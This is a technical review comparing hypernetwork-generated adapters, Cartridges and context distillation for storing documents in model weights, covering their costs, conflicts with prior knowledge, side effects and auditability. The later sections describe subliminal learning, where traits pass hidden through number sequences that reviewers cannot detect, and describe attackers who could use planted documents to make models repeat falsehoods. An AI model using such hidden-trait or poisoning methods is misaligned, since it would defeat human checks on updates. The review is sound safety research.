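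A Cartridge is a short set of keys and values, trained by gradient descent to replace the much longer set that the attention layers would store for the whole text. The model's weights don't change. Cartridges belong in this comparison because they are trained on data the model writes itself.

The software gives the model a piece of the text, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and asks it to start a conversation. There are five general types of request, including questions, summaries and creative tasks. One copy of the model writes the opening message and another answers it. Context distillation then trains the Cartridge, which the student copy receives instead of the text. This training updates only the Cartridge's keys and values.

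Eyuboglu and colleagues first tried training a Cartridge to predict the text itself. It memorised the text almost perfectly but made the model bad at answering other kinds of question. Similarly, SEAL gained almost nothing from training on the passage alone. Varying the requests also helped. On a test of translating from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, the score was 24.1 with a single general request and 32.0 with the five types.

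Across texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, Cartridges matched the quality of having the text in the prompt while using 38.6 times less memory, and a server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second at its peak. Quality kept rising with more training. For a model with 8 billion weights, training takes about 30 minutes per text on eight H100s, or four GPU-hours.

LoRA may not be the best form for hypernetworks to write when storing texts. Eyuboglu and colleagues used the same method to train LoRA adapters, which scored 4.5 points lower than Cartridges of about the same size on the translation test. As the LoRA adapters got larger, accuracy on a test of unrelated general knowledge fell from 54.7% to 45.3%, but with Cartridges it fell only to 54.3%. Charakorn and colleagues have already had their hypernetwork generate keys and values instead, and it was nearly perfect on the hidden-number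 test up to about 8,000 tokens.

### The direct comparison

Charakorn and colleagues compared Doc-to-LoRA with context distillation using the same base model, Gemma-2-2B, and one H200 GPU. Both methods produced an adapter that changes the same matrix in each layer. A larger model wrote the questions for distillation, but an "oracle" version trained on the test question itself instead.

These are the results on 2WikiMultihopQA, which has long texts:

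| Method | Share of the text-in-prompt score | Time per text | Extra memory for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, all layers at once | 85.7% | 0.21 s | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, one layer at a time | 84.4% | 0.55 s | 3.8 GB |
| Distillation, 5 generated questions | 70.4% | 73 s | 79.4 GB |
| Distillation, 25 generated questions | 74.5% | 465 s | 59.9 GB |
| Distillation, oracle | 90.1% | 40 s | 7.8 GB |

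Doc-to-LoRA was about 2,200 times as fast as distillation on 25 questions, and it scored higher. Distillation used a lot of memory because gradient descent has to keep intermediate results for many questions at once. Distillation on five questions used more memory than on 25, probably because it processed all five together instead of in small batches.

Doc-to-LoRA uses less memory when it writes weight changes one layer at a time. On research papers from QASPER, writing them for all layers at once took 31 GB, not far below the 39 to 46 GB that distillation took on the same papers. Writing them one layer at a time took less than 5 GB and still finished in about half a second.

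The second comparison used 100 examples from SQuAD and increased the number of generated questions:

| Method | Share of the text-in-prompt score | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86.6% | 0.09 s |
| Distillation, 20 generated questions | 50.6% | 129 s |
| Distillation, 50 generated questions | 60.1% | 312 s |
| Distillation, 100 generated questions | 65.0% | 631 s |
| Distillation, oracle | 98.8% | 9 s |

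Doc-to-LoRA is clearly faster than distillation, but its lead in quality is less certain. Distillation was still improving at 100 questions, and Charakorn and colleagues expect it to overtake Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands. Going from 50 to 100 questions added 4.9 points. If every further doubling added the same amount, distillation would match Doc-to-LoRA at about 2,100 questions, which would take 3.7 hours per passage. This is a crude extrapolation, and the number of questions needed could be higher because the gains were already shrinking.

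Distillation also did better elsewhere in the same paper. With 20 generated questions, it reached 68.9% on the main SQuAD test, compared with 50.6% on the 100 examples. Doc-to-LoRA reached 81.4% on the main test, a lead of 12.5 points, compared with 36 on the 100 examples. On QASPER, Doc-to-LoRA led distillation on 25 questions by 53.4% to 48.0%, but on MultiFieldQA it trailed by 48.1% to 52.8%.

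Nobody could use the oracle in practice, because it requires knowing the question in advance and getting its answer from a model that has read the text. But it shows that a rank-8 adapter can evidently hold the answer to one question almost perfectly. Distillation on generated questions therefore does worse because those questions don't cover the material in the test questions, or because the adapter has to hold much more at once.

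The distillation baseline may also be slower than it has to be. SEAL writes, trains on and tests a self-edit for a larger model in about 58 seconds of GPU time. Its answers may be worse, and the two papers score answers differently, but generating data and training on it clearly doesn't have to take ten minutes. However, even the oracle took between 9 and 40 seconds to train on a single question, so this approach won't get below a second without a much faster way to train.

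Charakorn and colleagues suggest combining the two routes by using a generated adapter as the starting point for distillation. A user would get a working adapter immediately, and further training could improve it later.

### When does meta-training pay for itself?

A hypernetwork saves computation overall only if it writes enough updates to repay its meta-training. If meta-training costs $C$, one round of fine-tuning costs $t_{\text{train}}$ and one generated update costs $t_{\text{write}}$, the break-even number of texts is

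$$n = \frac{C}{t_{\text{train}} - t_{\text{write}}}$$

Five days on eight GPUs is 960 GPU-hours, or about 3.5 million GPU-seconds. The update times above are for one GPU of the same type, so they can go into the formula without conversion.

| Method that Doc-to-LoRA replaces | Saving per text | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 5 questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 72 s | 48,000 texts |
| Distillation, 20 questions (SQuAD) | 129 s | 27,000 texts |
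| Distillation, 25 questions (2WikiMultihopQA) | 465 s | 7,400 texts |
| Distillation, 100 questions (SQuAD) | 631 s | 5,500 texts |

A company with 200 product manuals would therefore use less computation by fine-tuning on each one. But for a service that handles thousands of new documents a day, the network would save as much computation within days as it took to train.

These figures assume that the user would accept the lower quality of distillation. To match the hypernetwork's quality on SQuAD, distillation might need the 2,100 questions per text extrapolated above, and the hypernetwork would then break even after only about 260 texts. Compared with an update that takes as little compute as SEAL's (58 GPU-seconds), it would break even after about 60,000. Because the break-even point varies more than 200-fold with the choice of alternative, there is good reason to distrust any single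 figure.

The meta-training time is also uncertain. Charakorn and colleagues don't specify whether the five days include generating the training questions and answers for 3.2 million passages. If that took another five days, which is only an assumption, every number in the table would double. Each new base model also needs a new hypernetwork, so the meta-training has to be repeated. And better hypernetworks have taken much more training. CLIK took 39,000 hours, about 40 times Doc-to-LoRA's 960, so at a saving of 465 seconds per text it would need about 300,000 texts to break even. But its base model is twice as large, so each round of fine-tuning it replaces would probably take longer too.

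The break-even point compares total computation and leaves out how long a user waits. Meta-training happens before any user arrives, and someone who downloads a finished hypernetwork doesn't have to run it at all. A user in mid-conversation might accept a delay of 0.2 seconds but not one of ten minutes, even if there are only a few documents. For interactive use, generating an adapter is the only practical way to get a text into the weights, and the main alternative is to put the text in the prompt.

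### Compared with leaving the text in the prompt

For a single question, putting the text in the prompt is better. Doc-to-LoRA, SHINE and CLIK all have the base model read the text to write the adapter, so they require the same reading plus extra computation, and their answers are usually worse.

If people ask many questions about the same text, how much computation an adapter saves depends on whether the software would otherwise store the model's keys and values. For an 8,000-token manual and 100 questions, each with 100 tokens of question and answer, a model that rereads the manual every time processes 810,000 tokens. With stored keys and values, it reads the manual once and processes 18,000. Using an adapter also takes 18,000, plus a little computation to run the hypernetwork. Zhong and colleagues present CLIK as a way to spread the computation of reading a document over many questions,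 but storing the keys and values does this too.

The manual takes about 32 kilobytes as text and about 5 megabytes as a Doc-to-LoRA adapter, but the adapter saves memory when the model answers. In Charakorn and colleagues' tests on long documents, answering with the text in the prompt took around a gigabyte of memory, compared with less than 100 megabytes for any of the methods that put the text in the weights.

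Memory limits how many people one GPU can serve at a time. Eyuboglu and colleagues calculate that a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, they measured a 77-fold drop in peak throughput when the prompt grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. For busy services that handle long texts, the memory limit matters more than the processing needed to read them.

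The saving in computation alone would hardly justify meta-training. Doc-to-LoRA reads a long document and writes the adapter in about 0.2 seconds, so not having to reread the document for a question saves at most about that long, not counting faster generation afterwards. At that rate, it would take about 17 million questions to recover the 960 GPU-hours of meta-training.

Fine-tuning can also take less computation than keeping examples in the prompt, if the model answers enough questions. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), fine-tuning a model with 11 billion weights on a few examples took only about 20 times as much computation as GPT-3 needed for one question with 41 examples in its prompt. But GPT-3 is 16 times larger. If the smaller model had used the same prompt, fine-tuning would have saved computation only after about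 600 questions, or more if the prompt's keys and values had been stored and reused.

Leaving aside meta-training, Text-to-LoRA almost immediately saves more computation than it uses to write an adapter from a task description. Reading a text takes roughly one multiplication per model weight for each token. The text encoder has roughly 0.4 billion weights, so encoding a 50-token description takes about 20 billion multiplications, and the largest hypernetwork adds about 1.8 billion. Mistral-7B needs about 7 billion for every token it reads. Writing the adapter therefore takes about as much computation as reading three tokens, while three worked examples of 100 tokens each would add 300 tokens to the prompt. Text-to-LoRA also scored higher than three worked examples did. The single adapter trained on all the tasks did nearly as well as Text-to-LoRA and needs no extra computation for each task.

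A Cartridge suits a long text that people query often enough to justify four GPU-hours of preparation. If answering from the stored text took one GPU-second per question (an assumed figure) and a Cartridge cut this 26-fold, it would break even after about 15,000 questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that the training can run at night, when servers are less busy, so the effective cost may be lower.

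## What can each kind of update teach a model, and where does it fail?

An update can fail to teach a model something for three reasons. Its format may be unable to express the change. The format may allow the change, but the hypernetwork may be unable to produce it. Or the hypernetwork could produce it but hasn't learned to for that kind of input. Fine-tuning an adapter is also limited by the format but avoids the other two problems. Its results depend on the training examples instead.

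### Format, reach and training

A rank-8 adapter can act on only eight directions in each matrix, and rescaling a matrix's singular values leaves its singular vectors unchanged. How much these limits matter depends on what the model is being taught. A rank of one or two was enough for the tasks that the LoRA paper tested on GPT-3, but doubling Doc-to-LoRA's rank from 8 to 16 clearly improved its recall of passages.

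A hypernetwork can produce only a limited range of weight changes, because the outputs of a smooth function can't form a set with more dimensions than its input. Latitude and longitude, for example, can specify any point on the surface of a globe but none inside it. Text-to-LoRA turns a description into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, which its hypernetwork first compresses to 64. Its adapter for Mistral-7B has 3.4 million numbers, so the adapters it can produce for different descriptions form a set of at most 64 dimensions within a space of 3.4 million. The hypernetwork also takes the layer and the type of matrix as inputs, but these don't raise the limit because they are the same for every description.

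Document systems can put much more information into an update. Doc-to-LoRA summarises each chunk of text as eight vectors of 512 numbers for each of 26 layers, or 106,496 numbers in total, and uses them to produce an adapter of 2.4 million numbers. SHINE rearranges its final vectors directly into the adapter, so it has no narrow layer at that point.

A low ceiling does no harm if the useful adapters lie close to a low-dimensional set, because the hypernetwork only has to learn that set. Zhyper provides some indirect evidence that adapters for tasks do. It nearly matched Text-to-LoRA with only 512 numbers per adapter, though results on ten benchmarks don't establish that adapters for all tasks are so simple. Documents are harder because their facts can vary independently. Each of the 1,000 entries in a price list can change without the others, and an adapter that stores the list has to change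 with each one.

Gradient descent adjusts every number in an adapter separately, so it can in principle reach any adapter that the format allows, but it is difficult to find training examples that lead there. If none of the generated questions covers a manual's reset code, nothing in fine-tuning on them pushes the adapter to store it, even though the adapter has room for it.

The third limit comes from meta-training. Charakorn and colleagues trained Doc-to-LoRA on a mixture of web text and question-answering benchmarks. Documents of this kind mostly add to what the base model knows or agree with it, so the training data probably included few that correct it.

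### Documents that contradict the base model

*The Override Gap* (Cheng, Shi and Li, 2026) tested Doc-to-LoRA on documents that contradict well-known facts, such as a text saying that the capital of the UK has moved from London to Birmingham. With Gemma as the base model, the adapted model gave the document's answer to 53% of 194 questions about the changed facts. It correctly answered 96.7% of 245 questions about invented companies, people and treaties, where the base model had no prior knowledge for the documents to contradict.

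Cheng and colleagues then measured the probability that the base model, without an adapter, assigned to the original answer to each question. The adapter replaced the original answer 68% of the time in the quarter of questions where this probability was lowest, but only 16% of the time in the quarter where it was highest.

The pattern is less regular with Mistral-7B. Accuracy stayed between 55% and 59% over most of the range and fell to 19% only for the strongest preferences, which covered just 16 questions. The failure rate also depends heavily on which facts are tested. On 500 questions from CounterFact, a standard collection of false statements for testing model editing, the unmodified adapter gave the new answer 92.8% of the time.

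Cheng and colleagues explain the failures as a contest between two margins. A language model gives every possible answer a score, $\ell$, and usually outputs the one with the highest. The prior margin is the base model's score for the old answer minus its score for the new one. The adapter margin is how far the adapter shifts that difference towards the new answer. With $\ell'$ for scores after the update,

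$$\Delta_{\text{prior}} = \ell(\text{old}) - \ell(\text{new}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{adapter}} = \big[\ell'(\text{new}) - \ell(\text{new})\big] - \big[\ell'(\text{old}) - \ell(\text{old})\big]$$

The model gives the new answer if $\Delta_{\text{adapter}} > \Delta_{\text{prior}}$. For example, if the base model scores London at 12 and Birmingham at 4, $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ is 8. An adapter that raises Birmingham by 5 and lowers London by 1 has a $\Delta_{\text{adapter}}$ of 6, so the model still answers London. An adapter with twice the effect would have a $\Delta_{\text{adapter}}$ of 12, and the model would answer Birmingham.

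According to this account, the hypernetwork writes the right information too weakly. Its training rewards it for storing what a document says without distinguishing new facts from corrections, so it writes both at a strength that suits new facts. But the prior margin grows with how well the base model learned the old fact.

Cheng and colleagues measured both margins on all 194 questions, and the inequality predicted the outcome every time. They present this as the strongest confirmation, but it is almost true by definition. Rearranging the formula gives $\Delta_{\text{adapter}} = \ell'(\text{new}) - \ell'(\text{old}) + \Delta_{\text{prior}}$, so the inequality holds exactly when the updated model scores the new answer above the old one. The prediction can fail only if some other answer scores higher than both.

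Cheng and colleagues first describe the adapter margin, which measures the adapter's strength, as "approximately constant" across documents, but its standard deviation in their measurements was 1.61 times its average. They later claim only that it doesn't depend on the prior margin. That independence would be enough to explain why stronger preferences are harder to override.

### Amplifying the adapter

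If the adapter is too weak, multiplying it by a constant should help. Cheng and colleagues ranked the layers by the size of the generated matrices and multiplied the adapter by 1.75 in the top quarter. A second version first runs the question through the base model without an adapter. If the reply contains no phrase such as "I don't know", the software treats this as a conflict and doubles the adapter in the top third of the layers. Neither version needs training.

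The next table shows results for the best-known facts, such as the capitals of major countries and the chemical formula of water, and for invented facts. Qwen's generated adapters were about a quarter as large as Gemma's, so Cheng and colleagues multiplied Qwen's by 3 in both versions.

| Base model and type of fact | Adapter unchanged | Selected layers amplified | Amplified after checking the base model |
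|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, contradicted facts | 46.4% | 60.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemma, invented facts | 96.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Mistral, contradicted facts | 53.6% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Mistral, invented facts | 87.8% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Qwen, contradicted facts | 33.3% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, invented facts | 95.9% | 93.9% | 95.5% |

This is better evidence for the account than the match on 194 questions, because increasing the strength changed the answers. The choice of layers mattered too. On 30 of the hardest questions, the unchanged adapter was right 23% of the time. Amplifying the top quarter of layers raised this to 43%, amplifying a random quarter raised it to 31%, and amplifying the bottom quarter had no effect. Cheng and colleagues chose their settings on the same benchmark, but the gains persisted on 30 new questions, where the two versions raised accuracy from 50% to 70% and 77%.

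The check on the base model contributes little. It flags almost every question as a possible conflict, including most of those that don't need amplification, so the second version differs mainly by amplifying more. Even then, it replaced only 47% of the answers in the quarter of cases where the model's prior preferences were strongest. Amplification also doesn't distinguish corrections from falsehoods, and Cheng and colleagues warn that an attacker who chooses the document could use it to make the model repeat false statements.

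Leaving the document in the prompt worked better than the amplified adapter, provided the prompt also told the model to trust the document. On 130 of the harder questions, Gemma gave the document's answer 99.2% of the time with that instruction and 63.8% without it, compared with 76.9% for the adapter. Mistral followed the document on 98.3% of a smaller set of questions without the instruction.

### When prompt, adapter and base model disagree

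A real system will often have one document in the weights and another in the prompt. In *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when these sources conflict. They took 3,268 facts that Qwen3-8B already knew and had another language model write two different false versions of each. SHINE turned one version into an adapter, and the other went into the prompt.

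The model gave the prompt's answer in 57% of cases, the adapter's in 27%, its own original answer in 9% and some other answer in 7%. It had been more confident on average about the facts where it kept its original answer (a probability of 0.96) than about those where it switched to the prompt's answer (0.84) or the adapter's (0.89), which fits the finding about prior strength.

The model might have followed the prompt more often because the prompt's statements happened to be more plausible, so Zheng and colleagues swapped the false statements between the prompt and the adapter and ran the test again. The totals barely changed. In 71% of the cases where the model had followed the prompt, it did so again, although the prompt now contained the other statement. The cases where it had followed the adapter were less stable. It followed the adapter again in 46% of them, and in 40% it stuck with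 the same statement, which was now in the prompt.

SHINE seems to override the base model's answer much more often than Doc-to-LoRA did, but the tests aren't comparable. The SHINE test set that answer against two alternatives instead of one, and it used a different model, different facts and a different hypernetwork.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity with and without an adapter, just before the model answers. They split the difference into a part along the original activity vector and a part at right angles to it. Adding only the right-angled part to the unmodified model made the adapter's answer much more likely, while the other part had little effect. So the adapter seems to introduce a new signal instead of turning the old one down. On 100 new examples with all three sources in conflict, adding more of the average adapter signal or of the prompt's signal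 shifted the model towards the corresponding answer. This result, from a different hypernetwork, supports the idea that strength decides the outcome.

### Using a new fact together with an old one

Most uses of a fact involve combining it with others. If a document gives a company's headquarters as Portland, Oregon, a user may ask for the capital of the state where the company is based. The base model can already recall that Salem is the capital of Oregon, but it has to connect the two facts.

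Zheng and colleagues built two-step questions whose two facts came from different sources. The base model supplied real facts, and the adapter and the prompt supplied facts about invented people and places. In the single-chain version, the sources contained only the two facts needed. The two-chain version is a control, which I explain with an example below the table.

| First fact from | Second fact from | Correct, single chain | Correct, two chains |
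|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Prompt | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| Prompt | Base model | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Base model | Adapter | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Adapter | Base model | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Prompt | Adapter | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| Adapter | Prompt | 96.4% | 1.7% |

The model was fairly good at combining its own knowledge with facts in the prompt, but it almost never combined that knowledge with facts in the adapter. When the base model supplied the first fact and the adapter the second, 95% of the answers named the intermediate person or place instead of the final answer.

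The model could have scored the 96.4% in the last row without using the fact stored in the adapter. Suppose the adapter stores that Arlo's teacher is Mira, the prompt says that Mira was born in Tarsk, and the model is asked where Arlo's teacher was born. Tarsk is the only birthplace in the prompt, so the model can answer correctly without knowing who the teacher is. The two-chain version adds a second teacher and pupil to the adapter and a second birthplace to the prompt, so the model has to connect the facts to choose the right birthplace. Accuracy fell to under 2%.

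Losing the shortcut can't explain the whole drop, because guessing between the two birthplaces would have been right about half the time. In 88% of cases, the answer matched no name in either chain. Some of these answers may have been close, since in related three-step tests the model sometimes gave a name that was almost right. The control shows that the 96.4% didn't come from combining facts, but the model evidently had some further trouble with two chains.

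Cheng and colleagues got a very different result with Doc-to-LoRA. On 50 questions like the one about Oregon, it answered 68% correctly with Gemma and 78% with Mistral and Qwen. With the document in the prompt, Gemma scored 74%. These questions had no second chain, so shortcuts may have helped. The answer format may also matter, because Zheng and colleagues told the model to output only the final name, while Cheng and colleagues allowed 64 tokens and counted any reply that contained the right answer. A model with more room can first write that the company is in Oregon, which puts Oregon in its context, where combining facts works well. Neither group tested this explanation, but it would mean that generated adapters are less limited in practice than the 0.3% suggests.

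### Fine-tuned models also fail to use what they memorise

Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts they could hardly answer questions about beforehand. Each training question covered one fact, such as which protein an embryo expresses or which drug targets that protein. The test questions required two or more facts.

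The models memorised the single facts almost perfectly. On chained questions, such as which drug targets the protein that the embryo expresses, they scored only 30% with LoRA and 32% with full fine-tuning. They scored 91% and 85% on questions about what two facts have in common, such as which chemical exposure is linked to two given diseases. The answer to such a question is also the answer to each of the training questions behind it, so the model doesn't need to take a further step.

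Even where chained answers became reliable, they took longer to learn than the facts themselves. With LoRA, the models needed about 10 passes over the data to memorise the facts and 15 to use them. Larger models showed a similar delay, and training on more facts widened the final gap between recall and use.

Dai and colleagues think the facts end up in layers where the model's reasoning can't use them. To test this, they copied the internal activity for a fact from one layer to another while the model was answering. In many failed cases, this made the right answer much more likely, so the model did contain the fact. The best place to copy to varies by question and can only be found by trying many, but a fixed rule recovered 58% to 75% of the improvement from the best choices.

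The 30% for fine-tuning and the 0.3% to 3% for SHINE aren't directly comparable. The fine-tuned models had learned both facts in the same way, while SHINE's model had to combine a fact stored in an adapter with one stored in its original weights. The two studies also used different questions.

Developers can probably reduce this problem in both kinds of system by changing the training. A model that writes its own training data can include the consequences of a fact, as SEAL does when it lists implications, so it doesn't have to work them out when it answers. A hypernetwork can be meta-trained to produce updates that let the model combine facts. This helped PropMEND's editor, mostly with familiar people, places and relations.

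### Do larger hypernetworks generalise better?

Each hypernetwork that has failed so far was tested at only one size, so larger ones might do better. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained hypernetworks with 167 million to 2.8 billion weights. Their 1.25 million training questions came from a large database of facts and took one to four steps to answer. Each question came with a set of facts, usually four, of which one was relevant and the rest were random. The hypernetwork turned this set into a rank-4 adapter. If a question took several steps, the base model had to supply the other facts needed to answer it.

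The hypernetwork averages its input into a single vector, and the length of that vector limits the dimensions of its adapters. Making the vector 16 times as long, from 64 to 1,024 numbers, cut the loss (the error measure used in training) by about 23%, according to the fitted curve. But using 16 layers instead of one cut the loss by about 22% without raising this limit, so the limit was probably not the main obstacle in this experiment.

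In their main comparison, Dhankhar and colleagues varied the size of the base model from 0.5 to 14 billion weights and fitted curves of the form $\mathcal{L} = aT^{b}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $T$ is the number of weights in the base model. With $b = -0.226$, for example, doubling the base model's size multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.226}$, or 0.855, a 14.5% reduction. The table converts all their exponents in this way. Its last three rows cover philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering, which were absent from training.

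| Test questions | Hypernetwork | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 14.5% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| New domains | 12.0% | 9.9% | 11.9% |
| New domains, rephrased | 7.1% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| New domains, multiple choice | 11.2% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

As the base model grew, the hypernetwork improved slightly less than LoRA and full fine-tuning within the training domains and more outside them, although its advantage over full fine-tuning was negligible on ordinary questions from new domains. These are rates of improvement, and a method can improve faster but still perform worse. For a base model with 7 billion weights, the fitted curves give a loss within the training domains of about 0.43 for the hypernetwork, 0.38 for LoRA and 0.32 for full fine-tuning.

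The comparison has two other weaknesses. The hypernetwork grew from 0.3 to 2.8 billion weights because it has to output larger adapters for larger base models, while LoRA's rank stayed at 16. The base model also already knew more about the three new domains than about the training domains, so they are an easier test of generalisation than they appear. This affects the rephrased and multiple-choice questions less.

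A more basic problem is that the paper is unclear about what the hypernetwork receives at test time. According to the introduction, all the methods answer test questions without access to the facts, and the abstract describes a fixed adapter. But in the method section, the hypernetwork computes each adapter from a supplied set of facts, and another passage says the adapters depend on the facts "at inference time". The test facts also never appear in the training data.

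If the hypernetwork receives the relevant fact with each test question, it has information that the fine-tuned models lack, and its advantage in new domains is weak evidence of which method learns better. Its higher loss within the training domains would then be odd. If it receives no facts, no method could have learned the test facts from training, and the experiment measures how well each method trains the model to answer such questions from what it already knows. Either way, the result doesn't show that a larger hypernetwork stores more facts from documents.

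### Side effects on unrelated questions

An adapter changes the model's weights for every question, including ones unrelated to the document. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect with 200 questions from GSM8K and 200 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They averaged the scores over adapters for three unrelated documents.

| Adapter | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Mistral | TruthfulQA, Gemma | TruthfulQA, Mistral |
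|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 13.0% | 31.5% | 65.5% |
| Unchanged | 13.5% | 10.8% | 28.0% | 66.7% |
| Selected layers amplified | 13.8% | 11.0% | 23.3% | 67.5% |
| Amplified after checking the base model | 13.8% | 11.3% | 20.2% | 68.0% |

Most of the differences are a few points in either direction, which could be chance. But Gemma's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell further with each increase in strength, to about two thirds of its original level. On 20 other questions with counterintuitive answers, the stronger amplification reduced Gemma's accuracy from 60% to 44%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the disturbance pushes the model towards whichever answer seems more obvious. The multiplication that remedies contradictions strengthens this disturbance along with the correction.

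Their solution is to apply the adapter only when the question and the document share a word of at least four letters. This restored Gemma's score on TruthfulQA to 31.2% and hardly affected the corrections. The rule can miss a relevant question, such as one about the "WHO" when the document says "World Health Organization", though a list of abbreviations fixed most such cases in a small test. The software also has to keep the document's words for comparison, so the document is no longer stored only in the weights.

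Side effects can be much larger when an adapter changes the model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. For instance, vSFT's adapter for household chores made the agent much worse at looking up stored values. Fine-tuning has side effects too. With SEAL, for example, the model gradually forgets earlier passages.

### Combining many updates

A model that keeps learning will need to hold many updates at once. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a very small scale by joining three documents, each contradicting a well-known fact, and generating one adapter for the whole text. Across six such sets, the unchanged adapter replaced 3 of the 18 facts and the amplified one replaced 8. With one document at a time, the amplified adapter succeeded about 70% of the time. Cheng and colleagues attribute the drop to the limited capacity of a rank-8 adapter.

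Generating a separate adapter for each document avoids that limit but raises the question of how to combine them. Cheng and colleagues mixed pairs of adapters by averaging their $A$ and $B$ matrices separately. As the proportions shifted, the model moved smoothly from the first document's answer to the second's. An equal mixture weakens both, however:

$$\frac{B_1 + B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1 + A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big)$$

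Each document's change, $B_1A_1$ or $B_2A_2$, has only a quarter of its original strength, and the other two terms belong to neither document. Stacking the adapters, as Doc-to-LoRA does with chunks, gives $B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$ at full strength, but the rank and the total disturbance to answers on unrelated questions grow with every document. Doc-to-LoRA's hidden-number test provides little evidence of how well stacking works, because only one of the stacked chunks contained anything to remember.

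The evidence for fine-tuning is better here, because SEAL lost only about three points when it trained on 200 passages together instead of separately. Joint training can adjust the adapter until it works for all the passages, while a hypernetwork writes each adapter without information about the others. But joint training needs all the passages at once, and a model that keeps learning gets them one after another.

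## Can people check an update before it is applied?

The usual argument for updating a model through generated training data is that people can check the update first. A self-edit is text, so a reviewer can read what the model is about to learn and reject it. A hypernetwork outputs millions of numbers that a reviewer can't interpret, so people can't vet the updates it writes.

*From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument about agent skills, which are easy to read as documents and much harder to check as adapters. The argument depends on the assumptions that reading training data reveals what the data will do to a model and that nobody can read a weight change. Experiments since 2025 have cast doubt on both.

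### What each route leaves to examine

Suppose a manual gives a reset code as 4417. If a model writes a self-edit that gives the code as 4471, a reviewer can compare it with the manual and catch the mistake before training starts. If a hypernetwork instead writes an adapter that stores 4471, the reviewer can't see the mistake by reading the adapter's 2.4 million numbers, and it is found only when someone asks the model for the code.

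| | Data-mediated update | Adapter from a hypernetwork | Fast weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Source text | Source text or description | The tokens so far |
| Readable record of what the update should contain | Training examples | None | None |
| What turns the input into weights | Training settings and gradient descent | The hypernetwork | The slow weights |
| Result | New weights | New weights | A matrix that changes again at the next token |

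The training examples show what the model could have learned, but it learns only some of it. After training on lists of implications it had written itself, SEAL's model still answered fewer than half of the questions about a passage correctly. A reviewer who approved a list couldn't assume that the model had learned everything on it.

With fast weights, there is no separate update for people to approve. Qwen3-Next rewrites 18.9 million numbers at every token, so its developers can only approve the slow weights that generate the changes. The lack of approval is less of a concern because the changes normally disappear when the conversation ends, and because a prompt can also change a model's behaviour without anyone's approval.

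Transformer² is the easiest design to check when it uses a prompt or classifier to choose among its trained sets of multipliers, because developers can test every set before release.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model receives an instruction saying, for example, that it loves cats, and then continues sequences of random numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A student, the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining replies. After training, the student names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

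Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues studied it in open models, using 10,000 replies per student. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. A reviewer who read all 10,000 lists of numbers would have found no mention of wolves.

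The effect depends on conditions unrelated to the data's readability. The 50.4% came from a rank-32 adapter, while rank 8 gave 20.8% and rank 256 gave 22.0%. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, an instruction that the software places before every conversation. A student trained with a system prompt naming ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 13.0% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA.

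Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reach a different conclusion about LoRA in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, while training all its weights with plain gradient descent. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to be the same model, counting a student as affected if it favoured the animal more than every control student did.

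| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between different models seems possible but weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

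Traits transfer most strongly when the teacher and student are the same model, as when a model trains on its own writing. But such a model already has most of the traits it could pass on. Context distillation is probably riskier, because a hidden instruction in the document could influence the teacher's answers in ways a reviewer wouldn't notice. These experiments put the trait in a short instruction, so it is uncertain whether a long document would have the same effect.

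A program could measure part of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the originals only in how often each number came first in a reply. The random numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. But a reviewer would have to know in advance that these frequencies mattered and what different frequencies meant.

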